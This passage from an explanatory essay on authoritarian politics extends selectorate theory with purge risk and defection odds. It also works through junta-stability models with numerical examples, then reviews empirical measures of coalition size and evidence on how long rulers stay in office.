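Let ρ be the probability in each period that the current ruler drops a loyal insider. In the basic model, ρ is zero because everyone expects the ruler to keep choosing the same people. In practice, an insider may want a stronger guarantee than that expectation.

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, use selectorate theory as their example of a "pure spoils transfer", in which a ruler hands out rewards but gives up no power. Being in the coalition in one period gives members no way to stop the ruler from replacing them in the next. Meng and colleagues count a ruler as sharing power only when breaking the bargain would hurt the ruler.

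Svolik's work on power-sharing starts from the same difficulty, that a dictator's allies have no court to turn to and can defend their share of the spoils mainly by threatening to overthrow him. Gehlbach and colleagues summarise his 2009 model, in which the allies can't see clearly what the dictator is doing. He can take power at their expense while they are still unsure whether he has broken the bargain, and he may end up ruling alone, by which point they can no longer credibly threaten him.

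A ruler who can cheat supporters at will may find that nobody wants to fight for him. Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem* (2008) examines this problem, which Gehlbach and colleagues reduce to a game between a leader and two notables. The following example illustrates the game with invented numbers.

The leader faces two successive challenges. He survives each for certain if both notables help, with probability 0.65 if one does, and not at all if neither does. Helping costs a notable 10 each time, or 20 in all, and each notable gains 15 if the leader survives both challenges. A notable who helps both times would therefore lose 5 even if the leader survives, so the leader promises to pay each notable 5 after the first challenge. Surviving both challenges is worth 12 to the leader.

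If he keeps his promise to both notables, he is left with 12 − 10 = 2. If he cheats one and the other does not find out, he loses one helper but saves 5, which leaves him with 0.65 × 12 − 5 = 2.8 on average. He therefore cheats, and because the notables can predict this, they have no good reason to help him.

Suppose the two notables have a council where each learns whether the leader has paid the other. If he cheats one, both can abandon him, leaving him with nothing, so he pays both and both help him. The council protects the notables only because it lets them act together, since it commands no troops and can't give the leader orders. Giving them a way to bring him down also makes the leader safer, because he can now count on their help.

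The council helps only a leader of middling strength, which with these numbers means one who has between about a 58 and a 67 per cent chance of surviving with one helper. A weaker leader needs both notables so badly that he pays them even without it. A stronger leader can count on each notable's help in the second challenge, however he treated the other.

The founders' 2002 model rules out punishment of this kind, but real insiders can remember a colleague's disappearance. If they can also talk to one another about it, ρ should be lower.

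A council protects its members only if the ruler can't easily get rid of it. Meng and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which a ruler can't credibly promise to share power through institutions that are weak. The ruler would face few consequences for sacking the party's leaders, filling the high court with lackeys or cancelling the election. They cite a 2021 model by Powell in which a ruler offers a rival a permanent share of the budget and can then try to stop the deal from taking hold. If the sabotage is likely enough to succeed, the rival turns the offer down. In Sudan, the military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but little constrained it to keep its word, and it was still ruling in 2022.

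The age of an institution matters too. According to Meng and colleagues, a ruling party that existed before the regime took power usually has its own base and can constrain the ruler. A party created by a sitting president is usually a personal instrument, and many autocratic parties do not outlive their founders. A group that set up a governing council the week after seizing power would struggle to convince its members that the council protected them.

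Insiders who control armed force can hold a ruler to a promise when institutions can't. If someone other than the ruler runs the defence ministry and deals directly with the commanders, the ruler can't dismiss that person without risking a coup. Rebels who keep their weapons after a peace deal have similar protection. But both can also use their force to overthrow the ruler or break away. The Kurdish Peshmerga militia made it risky for Iraqi governments to go back on deals for regional autonomy, and when Baghdad was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used their existing government and army to secede in practice, though not formally.

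Meng and colleagues conclude that a ruler will share power only under three conditions. The other side must be able to punish a ruler who refuses, it must be willing to hold back once it has its share, and the ruler must accept having less. The third condition might fail even if the bargain guaranteed survival in office, because a ruler might prefer a few rich years to a long reign with little to spend.

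### Purges as a response to danger

*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) adds these dangers to selectorate theory. In its model, a ruler faces ordinary rivals, coups and mass uprisings, as well as shocks to health, the economy and government revenue. The ruler can respond by purging, democratising, or providing more public goods or private rewards. One of the main results is that a greater risk of removal by one route raises the risk of removal by the others.

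Their 2022 paper describes the model in words and explains why the risks are linked. A crowd has little chance against loyal troops, so people are more willing to rebel when they doubt the insiders' loyalty. Insiders become less loyal when they doubt that the ruler will last. Faced with an uprising, they can defend the ruler, join the rebels or remove the ruler themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recount that insiders in Algeria and Sudan removed Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after weeks of mass protest, and that this weakened the protests.

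A ruler who sees signs of a plot may purge the suspects, and may also drop some insiders to free up money for the rest. So ρ is neither zero nor fixed, but rises with the danger to the ruler. If the ruler can't tell plotters from loyal insiders, the loyal ones also have reason to be afraid, which weakens their loyalty when the ruler most needs it.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also point out that rulers prevent many potential coups by acting early. Ten years without a coup may mean that the insiders are loyal, or that the ruler purged them in time.

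Scholars disagree about when rulers purge. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect purges when the risk of a coup is high. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, studied purges of military officers between 1969 and 2003 and found that rulers purge when elites are temporarily unable to mount a coup, such as just after a coup has brought the ruler to power. Both could be right if rulers purge because they fear a later coup and choose a time when the victims can't retaliate. An insider may therefore be in more danger in the calm after the ruler seizes power than during an open crisis.

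Later versions of the theory also allow for coups when the coalition is small. *Coups* (2025), another extension, finds that one condition for a coup is that the coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off. That size can be small or medium.

### The cost of loyalty with both risks

None of these works combines q and ρ in a single formula for the cost of loyalty, but the basic condition can be extended to include both. Suppose, as before, that the ruler hands out only private goods. Suppose also that an insider who loses her place gets nothing from then on, and that a successor, once established, treats insiders as the present ruler does.

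An insider who stays gets m/W this period. She gets it again next period only if the ruler has not dropped her, which has probability 1 − ρ. The value of her place, V, is therefore

V = (m/W)/(1 − δ(1 − ρ))

If she defects, she gets her share of the challenger's whole budget, R/W, and then has a chance q of a similar place. She is indifferent when V = R/W + δqV. Solving for m gives

m = R(1 − δ(1 − ρ))/(1 − δq)

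With ρ = 0 and q = W/S, this is the original formula.

Purge risk works like danger money. With ten insiders and q near zero, the challenger's offer is worth 100 to each, so the ruler has to make each insider's place worth 100 as well. A safe place is worth that much if it pays 10 a period. If the ruler drops a fifth of the insiders every period, it has to pay 28, and the total rises from 100 to 280. Other combinations cost as follows, again with R = 1,000 and δ = 0.9:

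| Purge risk (ρ) | q near 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 182 | 357 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 345 | 679 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 509 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 370 | 673 | 1,321 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,964 |

With ρ = 0.3 and q = 0.8, loyalty costs about 1,321, which is more than the ruler has. A ruler can't buy loyalty when 1 − ρ is less than q, that is, when an insider is less likely to keep her place with the ruler than with the challenger. Either side can offer her at most a share of the whole budget this period, so the ruler can match the challenger's payment but can't beat it. Her choice then depends on who is more likely to keep her, which here is the challenger, with probability 0.8 compared with the ruler's 0.7. Patience changes the price of loyalty but not this threshold.

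(If losing a place means prison or death, she has more at stake, but the breaking point stays the same as long as both men are equally harsh. If the ruler shoots people and the challenger would pension them off, she will switch at a lower q.)

Purges alone do not make insiders defect. When a defector has almost no chance with a successor, a ruler can drop half the inner circle every period and still keep the others loyal for 550, a little over half the budget. This may be partly why Stalin's colleagues stayed with him. Insiders will abandon a ruler who can still pay them only if they fear the ruler and also have a better alternative, and the fragmentation argument usually accounts only for the fear.

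Mugabe's fall looks like a case where they had both. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that he kept the army and the elite loyal while the economy collapsed, and that they turned on him over his failing health and the prospect of his wife succeeding him. He had sacked Mnangagwa as vice-president nine days before the standoff began, so purge risk had gone up and Mnangagwa's supporters could reasonably expect to be next. They had also worked with Mnangagwa for years and already knew whom he liked, so q was high for his friends. The case illustrates the rule but doesn't test it, because one could easily tell a story like this about almost any coup afterwards.

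In the table, when q is near zero, a ruler who could convince insiders that they no longer faced a 20 per cent risk of being purged would save 180 a period. A ruler might therefore welcome a council or party that made purges harder.

Giving insiders their own troops is less clearly worth it for the ruler. Suppose it cuts ρ from 0.2 to zero but makes the insiders useful to any successor. If q rises from near zero to 0.5, loyalty costs 182 instead of 280, and the ruler gains. If q rises to 0.8, loyalty costs 357, and the ruler would have done better to leave them unarmed. Neither figure includes the risk that an insider uses the troops to take the ruler's place.

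Fear of a coup can also reinforce itself. Suppose q is 0.5 and the ruler spends 300 a period, more than the 182 needed when insiders feel safe. If rumours of a purge raise ρ to 0.3, the cost of loyalty rises to 673. The ruler must then more than double spending at once or become an easy target, which gives the ruler more reason to purge.

A ruler's illness has much the same effect as the risk of a purge, because the next ruler will reshuffle the circle. With q near zero, an even chance that the ruler dies this period raises the cost to 550. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2018 data, leaders who were expected to die soon were much more likely to be overthrown, especially where the coalition was small.

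The rule can mislead if the period is the wrong length, because q applies only once, at the change of ruler, while ρ applies every period. Suppose a ruler drops 20 per cent of insiders a year, and a defector has a 90 per cent chance of keeping her place under the new ruler. If the challenger can hand out a full year's revenue at once, loyalty costs nearly one and a half times the budget. If he can hand out only a month's revenue, the current ruler's chance of dropping her in that month is under 2 per cent, and loyalty costs about a quarter of the budget. An observer therefore has to work out how much the challenger could pay at once before comparing the two risks.

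### How an observer could estimate q and ρ

The best guide to q is what happened to the people who changed sides the last time a ruler fell. A researcher should count them separately from those who held out and follow them for several years. After Mugabe fell, Chiwenga's career would have been more informative than the average minister's.

If there is no precedent, an observer can ask what an insider could still offer a successor after he takes power. Troops who obey her personally, or a following in a region he needs, would still be useful to him, but knowing when the palace guard changes would help only during the takeover. Corda's figures also suggest that ministers are safer after a resignation or death inside the ruling party than after a coup.

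The average q can mislead when insiders know the challenger well. If he has been their colleague for twenty years, his friends can be nearly certain of keeping their places and his enemies nearly certain of losing theirs. A ruler with no spare supporters needs every insider, so the challenger's friends are the greatest threat to him.

An observer can estimate ρ by counting the loyal insiders the ruler has dropped in recent years and dividing by the number of insiders and the number of years. It is hard to tell who was loyal, since rulers often call the people they drop traitors. The pattern of dismissals helps. According to *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies*, leaders of dominant parties tend to replace ministers around elections, while personalist rulers shuffle them more arbitrarily. A minister in a dominant-party government therefore has some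 idea when her job is at risk, while one under a personalist ruler might lose hers at any time.

Past rates can go out of date quickly. A dictator learns from a failed coup that some of the elite are disloyal, and he is temporarily stronger after it. *The Morning After*, which draws on the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships, identifies this as a time of high purge risk for ministers. A shock from abroad can also raise the risk. *Elite Change without Regime Change* reports that African autocrats dismissed many core members of their cabinets at the end of the Cold War and brought in opposition politicians. Many of those regimes survived, as one would expect if the dismissed ministers had nowhere better to go.

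An observer should also look at what protects insiders from the ruler. It is a good sign if insiders can meet without the ruler, if their party is older than the ruler's time in office, or if someone other than the ruler controls the guard. New posts that duplicate old ones are a worse sign. For example, Abiy gave the defence ministry to Lemma Megersa, who had made his rise possible, but created a Ministry of Peace alongside it as a counterweight. It is also a good sign if insiders have survived several reshuffles, unless the ruler's health is failing. A trusted heir may then help, because insiders can hope to get on as well with the heir as they did with the ruler.

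Suppose a ruler with ten insiders has dropped three loyal ones in five years, and four of the five people who switched sides at the last change of ruler kept their places. Then a loyal insider's yearly risk of being dropped, ρ, is about 0.06, and the chance that someone who switches sides keeps their place, q, is about 0.8. If a challenger could hand out a year's revenue at once, loyalty would cost about 550 out of 1,000. But the estimate of q rests on only five people. If q were 0.5, loyalty would cost only 280, and if it were 0.95, loyalty would cost 1,062, which the ruler could not afford. More evidence about q would help much more here than a better count of the selectorate.

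## Checking what changes when only two or three people matter

A defector's chance of keeping her place, q, is an average, so it is of little use to a leader who depends on two particular people. The selectorate model suits a ruler with many interchangeable insiders. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give insiders equal weight to keep the mathematics simple. This matters little in a coalition of a thousand, where a few unusual people hardly alter the total, but it matters more in a coalition of two, where one unusual person is half the membership.

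Under the cost formula, a leader with two insiders, a selectorate of a million, a budget of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9 pays a total of 100, or 50 to each insider. Insiders in the model can only choose between the leader's offer and the challenger's, so they can't bargain. A real insider can refuse 50 and demand more if the leader would fall before finding a replacement. If any one of the three could ruin the other two, they might bargain as equals and take about 333 each.

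Insiders in a very small group can also act together, which the model leaves out. Two insiders who meet every day can agree to replace the leader with one of themselves. They have to consider how they would treat each other afterwards, rather than guess how a stranger would treat them.

### Why a ruler might keep spare supporters

A challenger in the basic model needs W backers of his own, so paying an insider he doesn't need wastes money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare this requirement to a constructive vote of no confidence, a parliamentary rule under which members can dismiss a government only by agreeing on the next one. Palace plotters may not face this requirement, since they can arrest the ruler first and look for allies afterward.

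Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that if a challenger can win merely by breaking up the ruler's circle, the ruler will "oversize" it by keeping more than W supporters. If the circle has A members, A − W + 1 must defect to leave the ruler with fewer than W, so each extra member gives the challenger one more person to bribe. When A equals W, one defection is enough, and the challenger can offer the whole budget to a single person instead of dividing it among W people.

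Their appendix gives a loyalty condition for this case. With private goods only, it works out as the usual cost of loyalty, with A/S in place of W/S, multiplied by A/(A − W + 1). For a junta with five necessary commanders, twelve candidates, a budget of 1,000 and δ = 0.9, the costs are:

| Commanders in the circle (A) | Defections that bring the ruler down | Cost of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 800 |
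| 6 | 2 | 545 |
| 7 | 3 | 491 |
| 8 | 4 | 500 |
| 10 | 6 | 667 |

When the challenger also has to assemble five backers, the ruler pays this junta only 160. Here even the cheapest circle, which has seven members, costs the ruler about three times as much. Adding more than two spares raises the cost, because with most of the twelve candidates already inside, a defector has less reason to fear that a successor would leave her out.

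Someone outside the coalition can replace a member only if she can do that member's job. If one member commands the only army nearby and another controls the only source of money, the ruler can't replace either. Very small coalitions are often small because their members are irreplaceable, and in those cases a single defection is always enough to bring down the ruler.

### Tullock's prediction that juntas shrink to one man

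The economist Gordon Tullock expected such groups to shrink until one person was left. In his 1987 book *Autocracy*, he described a junta in which one member builds up power and tries to take over. If he succeeds, he rules alone, but if he fails, the others get rid of him and the process repeats in the smaller junta. *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) quotes his summary: "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man".

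Tullock predicts, as the fragmentation argument does, that the members will turn on one another, but he expects power to always stay within the group.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Tullock overlooked the members' foresight. Removing a colleague changes the balance of power among those who remain, and whoever is then the weakest may well be the next to go. Since no court can enforce the survivors' promises to each other, a member who expects to be the weakest has good reason not to help.

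### A model in which everyone sees the next round coming

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin had already worked out which groups can last. They published the theory in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, which may just mean guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Nobody holds the special position of ruler. A ruling group must be strong enough to defeat its rivals. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup that would itself be stable is both able and willing to throw out the rest.

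In the 2008 theory, members receive their rewards once, after the group has settled. The reply to Tullock has them collect rewards every period, for ever, which makes it possible to ask how much patience matters. Each period goes as follows:

1. A member of the ruling group proposes a new ruling group.
2. The members of the present group vote in turn, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's power.
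3. If those in favour hold more than half of the present group's power, the new group takes over next period. Otherwise another member makes a proposal.
4. If no proposal passes, the group stays as it is.

The members of the ruling group divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power. A member with 3 units of power gets a quarter of the prize in a group with 12 units in total, and three sevenths in a group with 7, so everyone would like to belong to as weak a group as possible. Every change of membership has a small cost, and anyone the others expel loses their vote.

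The definition of a self-enforcing group refers to smaller self-enforcing groups, so it is easy to apply by starting with the smallest. One person alone is always self-enforcing. A larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group inside it has more than half of the larger group's power. If several do, the one with the least total power takes over, because each of its members gets a bigger share there than in any of the others.

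### Three members with powers 3, 4 and 5

Three members, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Throwing anyone out takes more than half of their total power of 12, so no member can do it alone, but any two can throw out the third.

Suppose B proposes that he and A throw out C. Their combined power is 7, which is enough, and A's share of the prize would rise from 25 to 43 per cent. But B would then have 4 of the remaining 7 units, more than half, and could throw out A in the next period. A anticipates this and votes against the proposal, as does C, so B loses by 8 to 4.

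The other two pairs have the same problem. If A and C got rid of B, C would then throw out A. If B and C got rid of A, C would then throw out B. In every pair, the weaker partner has more to lose than to gain, so all three stay. Because no two of them could trust each other after removing the third, the group lasts even if its members don't like or trust one another.

This also explains why a two-person group can't last in the model unless its members have exactly equal power. Otherwise, one of them has more than half of the power and needs nobody's consent. Acemoglu and colleagues call pairs "generically" unstable because exact ties are the only exception. They conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

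The usual way of counting W would not show why the three stay together. If C is the leader, he needs only A or B to defeat the other, so W is one and the second partner looks unnecessary. In the selectorate model, C could save money by dropping that partner. Here, the remaining partner would refuse to go along with it, because the other partner protects her from C.

### Adding a fourth member with power 10

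If D joins with a power of 10, the total is 22, so a subgroup needs more than 11 to throw out the rest. D is by far the strongest but has just under half the total power.

| Subgroup | Power | Could it throw out the rest? | Would it then last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 3, 4, 5 or 10 | No | Yes |
| A and B; A and C; B and C | 7; 8; 9 | No | No |
| A and D; B and D; C and D | 13; 14; 15 | Yes | No, D would throw out the other |
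| A, B and D | 17 | Yes | No, D has 10 of the 17 |
| A, C and D | 18 | Yes | No, D has 10 of the 18 |
| B, C and D | 19 | Yes | No, D has 10 of the 19 |
| A, B and C | 12 | Yes | Yes |

Only A, B and C together can take over and last, so they throw out D. The shrinking then stops, because they are back in the stable group of three. D can't save himself by offering one of them a generous alliance, because once the other two were gone, nothing would stop him from throwing out his ally as well.

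If D had 13 units instead of 10, he would have more than half of the total of 25. He could then throw out everyone else without needing their votes, and their foresight would not help them. In this model, a member with more than half of the power always rules alone.

D's position is an odd one. With anything between 5 and 12 units, he is strong enough to frighten the others but too weak to defeat them together. More guns are useless to him unless they take him past 12. He would do better to give some up. With 4.5 units, he could join A and B in a stable group with a total of 11.5, and C, now the strongest, would be the one to go. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example in their reply to Tullock, who had expected members to arm themselves for the final contest. (Disarming would have to be visible and hard to reverse, or the others would be foolish to rely on it.)

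An experiment gives some support to the idea that people avoid partners who are too strong. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) put 240 participants in Wuhan into groups of four to divide a sum of money. Three members of each group had 4 votes each, and the fourth had either 7 or 9. The strong player could win with any one partner, while the weak players could win without the strong player only if all three united.

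When the players agreed on the coalition and the division of the money at the same time, having 9 votes instead of 7 made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning coalition. In other sessions, they formed the coalition first and divided the money later, which required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 votes needed a single partner's consent, but one with 9 held 9 of the coalition's 13 votes and could take everything. In these sessions, players with 9 votes got into the winning coalition significantly less often than players with 7, and earned less on average. Letting players make promises beforehand did not solve the problem.

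The participants in the experiment were anonymous and changed groups every round, so they could not build a reputation for keeping their word. Partners who had worked together for years might have found a strong player's promises easier to believe. Still, the participants acted on the fear central to the model, even though they were risking only a little money.

### Groups of five, six and seven

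The same method can be applied to larger groups. Suppose the members have nearly equal power, though never exactly equal:

| Members | Smaller group that could take over and last | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The stronger member | One person rules |
| 3 | None | The group lasts |
| 4 | Three members | The group shrinks to three |
| 5 | Three members | The group shrinks to three |
| 6 | Three members | The group shrinks to three |
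| 7 | None | The group lasts |

Seven members can stay together because throwing out the rest would take at least four of them, and groups of four, five and six are unstable. Nobody wants to join a plot that leaves them in a group about to shrink again. A group of five loses two members, but the remaining three have no reason to throw out anyone else.

A stable group can still be fragile. If one of three members dies of natural causes, the other two are left as an unstable pair. If one of seven dies, three of the survivors can throw out the other three. Recruiting is not always wise either, since a fourth partner of about equal strength would upset a stable group of three.

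Whether a junta shrinks depends on its members' power as well as their number. Four members with powers of 1, 2, 4 and 6.5 can stay together. The three weaker members have just enough combined power to throw out the strongest, but the one with 4 would then dominate the other two, so those two won't agree to it.

### How far ahead the members have to look

Acemoglu and colleagues find that Tullock is right if members care very little about the future. A then accepts B's offer, enjoys her larger share for one period and loses everything in the next. The junta shrinks to one person, as Tullock predicted, but not necessarily the strongest. In the example, B, with a power of 4, ends up ruling because C was removed first.

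The members don't need much patience to avoid this. If A stays, she gets a quarter of the prize in every period, worth 0.25/(1 − δ). If she joins B, she gets three sevenths once and then nothing. Ignoring the small cost of a change, staying is better whenever δ is above about 0.42. The other pairs are less tempting to their weaker members, so that much patience is enough to keep all three together.

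A shared danger may divide the members, because it can make A too impatient to stay, just as it can with insiders in the selectorate model. With δ = 0.9 and an even chance that the whole regime will fall before the next period, she is only just patient enough to stay. If the chance of collapse were 60 per cent, she would take the money.

A more serious weakness is that the outcome of each fight is certain in the model. A refuses to join B because she knows she would lose to him later. Real partners may be unsure which of them is stronger, and luck or a first strike may decide who wins.

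Suppose A and B could get rid of C for certain but would then fight each other for the whole prize. With δ = 0.9, A gains on average by joining the plot if her chance of beating B is above 23 per cent, and B gains if his chance of beating A is above 31 per cent. If both put the odds at 40 to 60, both want to go ahead, and the group of three breaks up even though everyone is patient and nobody is overconfident.

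The members' attitudes to risk can reverse this result. Suppose they value money by its square root, as in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 paper. A now needs a 48 per cent chance of beating B, and B needs a 56 per cent chance of beating A. These chances add up to more than 100 per cent, so A and B won't both join unless at least one of them overestimates his or her chances. A high risk of death for the loser would make them even more cautious. A group of three is therefore much less stable if its members are ambitious and willing to gamble than if they mainly want to keep what they have.

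### Why protecting one partner can endanger another

The group of three survives because A can't rely on B. Anything that made B's promise believable would put C in danger.

Acemoglu and colleagues show this by comparing the junta with a legislature, where members outside the governing coalition keep their votes. Give A, B and C the same powers of 3, 4 and 5. A and B can now form a government without C. If B later tries to drop A, she and C can outvote him by 8 to 4. A is safe, so she joins B, and C goes into opposition. The ruling group in a junta therefore has at least as much total power as the one in a legislature with the same members, and often more. (That is a comparison within a given set of contenders, and a legislature usually starts with far more of them.)

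A rule that made purges harder could have the same effect. Suppose it took more than two thirds of a group's power to throw anyone out. B and C together have 9 of the 12 units, enough to remove A. They would then be a stable pair, because C has only 5 of their 9 units, too few to throw B out. B could therefore safely join C against A, which he would have refused to do under simple majority rule because C could have thrown him out next.

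Close friendship, a marriage between two families or a shared army might have the same effect as the rule. An observer who learns that two of three partners trust each other completely should worry about the third. Protecting all three would have a different effect, because no pair could carry out a purge if any one member of the council could block it.

### Which fear holds which group together

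In both theories, a would-be plotter stays loyal because she fears that promises made to her would be broken and she would have nobody to appeal to. In the selectorate model, she fears that the challenger would replace her once in power. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, she fears that her fellow plotters would drop her without needing a replacement.

This difference matters when the number of qualified outsiders changes. In the selectorate model, adding a hundred officers who could do an insider's job makes that insider more loyal. In the other model, the added officers have no effect unless they bring power of their own, in which case they can make a stable group unstable.

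Which theory fits depends on whether an insider would keep her power if she lost her post. If she commands the palace guard, for example, and the guard would obey anyone the leader appointed in her place, her power comes from the post. She is replaceable, and selectorate theory fits even if the coalition has only two or three members. If the guard would stay loyal to her after her dismissal, the power is her own, and what matters is which of her partners could force her out and what they would do next.

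It takes both theories to explain many groups. Three generals with personal armies may hold one another in check while each depends on officers who are easy to replace. Whether A, B and C stay together then depends on how much power each has, and each needs loyal officers to keep that power. D has more than half of the power, so he has no partners to fear, but he still has to keep his soldiers loyal.

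Acemoglu and colleagues treat each member's power as fixed, which is a risky assumption where officers can change sides. Suppose C secretly persuades half of A's force to join him. The powers of A, B and C go from 3, 4 and 5 to 1.5, 4 and 6.5. The total is still 12 and nobody has left the junta, but C now has more than half the power and no longer needs anyone's vote. A and B could have stopped him before then by acting together, but only if they noticed what he was doing and could trust each other long enough to stop him.

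## Checking the prediction against the historical record

C can win over A's officers in secret because outsiders, and often the members themselves, can't see how much power each member of a junta has. Researchers who compare hundreds of governments also can't determine who could take over each one's presidential guard next week, so they estimate W and S from general data on political institutions. This gives them fairly good evidence on how long rulers last, but much weaker evidence on whether insiders stay loyal, and hardly any on groups of two to ten people.

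### How researchers measure W and S

In their 2003 book, the theory's founders gave every government one of five scores for W (0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1) and one of three for S (0, ½ or 1). They based the scores on standard data on political institutions, notably the Polity IV ratings of how democratic countries are. The scores are not counts of people, so a junta that depends on five officers and a party state that depends on five thousand officials can both score 0 for W.

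The S score matches the theory even less closely. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that it is based partly on whether a country has a legislature, but having a legislature doesn't indicate how many officers could command the guard. A junta with five necessary commanders could easily get the same S score whether twelve officers or a thousand could fill their posts.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that W and W/S, measured this way, correlate at 0.99, where 1 would mean they move in perfect step. Statistical tests therefore cannot separate the effect of a small coalition from that of a small ratio. Ten insiders drawn from twenty people and ten drawn from a million form coalitions of the same size, but the ratios are very different. The theory's founders called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to check whether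 politics broadly follows the theory.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* is harsher about autocracies, concluding that the flawed measures put the book's central claims about the survival of rulers in doubt. W, the index of coalition size, also correlates at about 0.8 with democracy, so a finding about small coalitions may really be a finding about dictatorships. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith answered in 2018 that nobody had offered a systematic improvement, and they repeated their main tests with Polity's democracy score in place of W. Those tests show that their results don't depend on the details of the index, but they can't show that coalition size drives the results.

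Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later built a finer measure, presented in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). It uses ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects experts' judgements of political systems. They compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type to see how well each accounts for 30 measures of government policy. The new measure runs from 0 to 1, but it is still an index of institutions. In Melnick and colleagues' data, which cover 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, about three quarters of the observations score above 0.4.

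Another approach is to ask country experts which groups keep a regime in power. In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 experts about some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. A group counts as a supporter if it backs the regime and if losing its support would substantially raise the chance that the regime falls. This definition is close to that of W, but it applies to whole social groups, such as landowners or the urban middle classes, and to the regime rather than to one ruler.

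The experts chose among five sizes of coalition. The smallest is about 1 per cent of the population or less, which is up to about half a million people in a country of 50 million. Five generals would fall into the same category as an officer corps of 50,000. A statistical model turns the experts' answers into a continuous scale, but it can't recover a distinction they weren't asked to make. The experts also agree less about very small and very large coalitions than about medium-sized ones.

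In these data, a regime's type is an unreliable guide to the size of its coalition. Dominant-party regimes have the largest coalitions of any autocracies on average, but more than a tenth of the observations of military regimes, including Egypt under Nasser, score higher than the median dominant-party regime.

### How long rulers last

The survival chapter of the 2003 book predicts that a ruler with a large coalition faces a high and roughly constant risk of losing power. For a ruler with a small coalition, the risk is high at first, while the ruler is still replacing people inherited from the takeover, and then falls.

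Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this in their 2018 study of leaders' health. They used Archigos, a dataset of national leaders, which they extended to the end of 2016. It records when and how each leader left office. Irregular removal means mainly coups and revolts:

| W score | Median years in office | Mean years in office | Leaders removed irregularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 46% |
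| ¼ | 1.3 | 4.5 | 26% |
| ½ | 2.2 | 4.6 | 21% |
| ¾ | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.7% |

Mean tenure is highest for rulers with the smallest coalitions, as the theory predicts, but median tenure does not follow this pattern. Where W is ¼, half of all rulers left office within 16 months, the shortest median in the table. The mean is high for small coalitions because a minority of their rulers stay for decades. Rulers with small coalitions are the most likely to leave office in their first year, and also the most likely to still be in office ten years later.

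A second test allows for the leader's age and the country's wealth, population and economic growth. It covers 1,473 leaders and 1,220 removals by domestic opponents. In the model, the risk of removal changes with time in office, t, in proportion to t^(p − 1). If p is 1, the risk is constant, and if p is less than 1, it falls. The estimates of p come to about 0.51 for the smallest coalitions and 0.99 for the largest. Together with separate estimates for each way of losing power, they imply the following risks in year ten, as a percentage of the risk in year one:

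| How the ruler loses power | Smallest coalitions (W = 0) | Largest coalitions (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any domestic removal | 32% | 98% |
| Under the regime's own rules, including retirement | 23% | 112% |
| By coup, revolt or other irregular means | 82% | 31% |

The top row supports the prediction. By year ten, a ruler with the smallest coalition faces about a fifth of the risk of an otherwise similar ruler with the largest one. Term limits don't explain the gap, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results when they left out term-limited leaders.

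The bottom row fits the theory less well. For the smallest coalitions, the risk of irregular removal hardly falls over ten years, and the estimate is compatible with no fall at all. If insiders grew more loyal as the ruler worked out whom to trust, coups should become rarer. Irregular removal also includes popular uprisings and rebel victories, which may hide some of any decline in coups, but insiders were responsible for about two thirds of the cases in Svolik's count of dictators who fell by nonconstitutional means. The 31 per cent for large coalitions means little, because their leaders so rarely fall to coups or revolts.

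Only removal under the regime's own rules becomes much rarer. Some of this decline may well reflect loyalty, because a party committee that votes out its leader has defected, just as a general who arrests him has. But a ruler can also make such removals rarer by packing the committee or no longer convening it, without making anyone more loyal.

A falling average risk doesn't prove that any individual ruler has become safer. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, found that leaders in 15 African countries had about a 17 per cent chance of losing power in their first year and about half that after ten years. If half of a group of rulers had a constant 40 per cent chance of falling each year and the other half a constant 5 per cent chance, the average risk would be 22.5 per cent in the first year but under 6 per cent in the tenth, because nearly all the high-risk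 rulers would have gone by then. Real data probably contain some of this sorting, but the 2018 tests can't measure how much.

The same tests give results for the selectorate that look better for the theory. Going from the lowest S score to the highest cuts the risk of irregular removal by about 80 per cent, raises the risk of removal under the rules by about 60 per cent, and halves the risk overall. The theory says a ruler should have less to fear from a coup when a large pool of replacements makes insiders easier to drop. However, the S score partly records whether there is a legislature, so the test can't rule out the opposite explanation, that a legislature might prevent coups by protecting insiders from the ruler, like the council in Myerson's model.

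Rulers also tend to stay in power longer where natural resources provide more of the national income. In the 2018 data, when that share is ten percentage points higher, the risk of removal is about 17 per cent lower. This fits the suggestion by the theory's founders that spare money helps a ruler survive a crisis.

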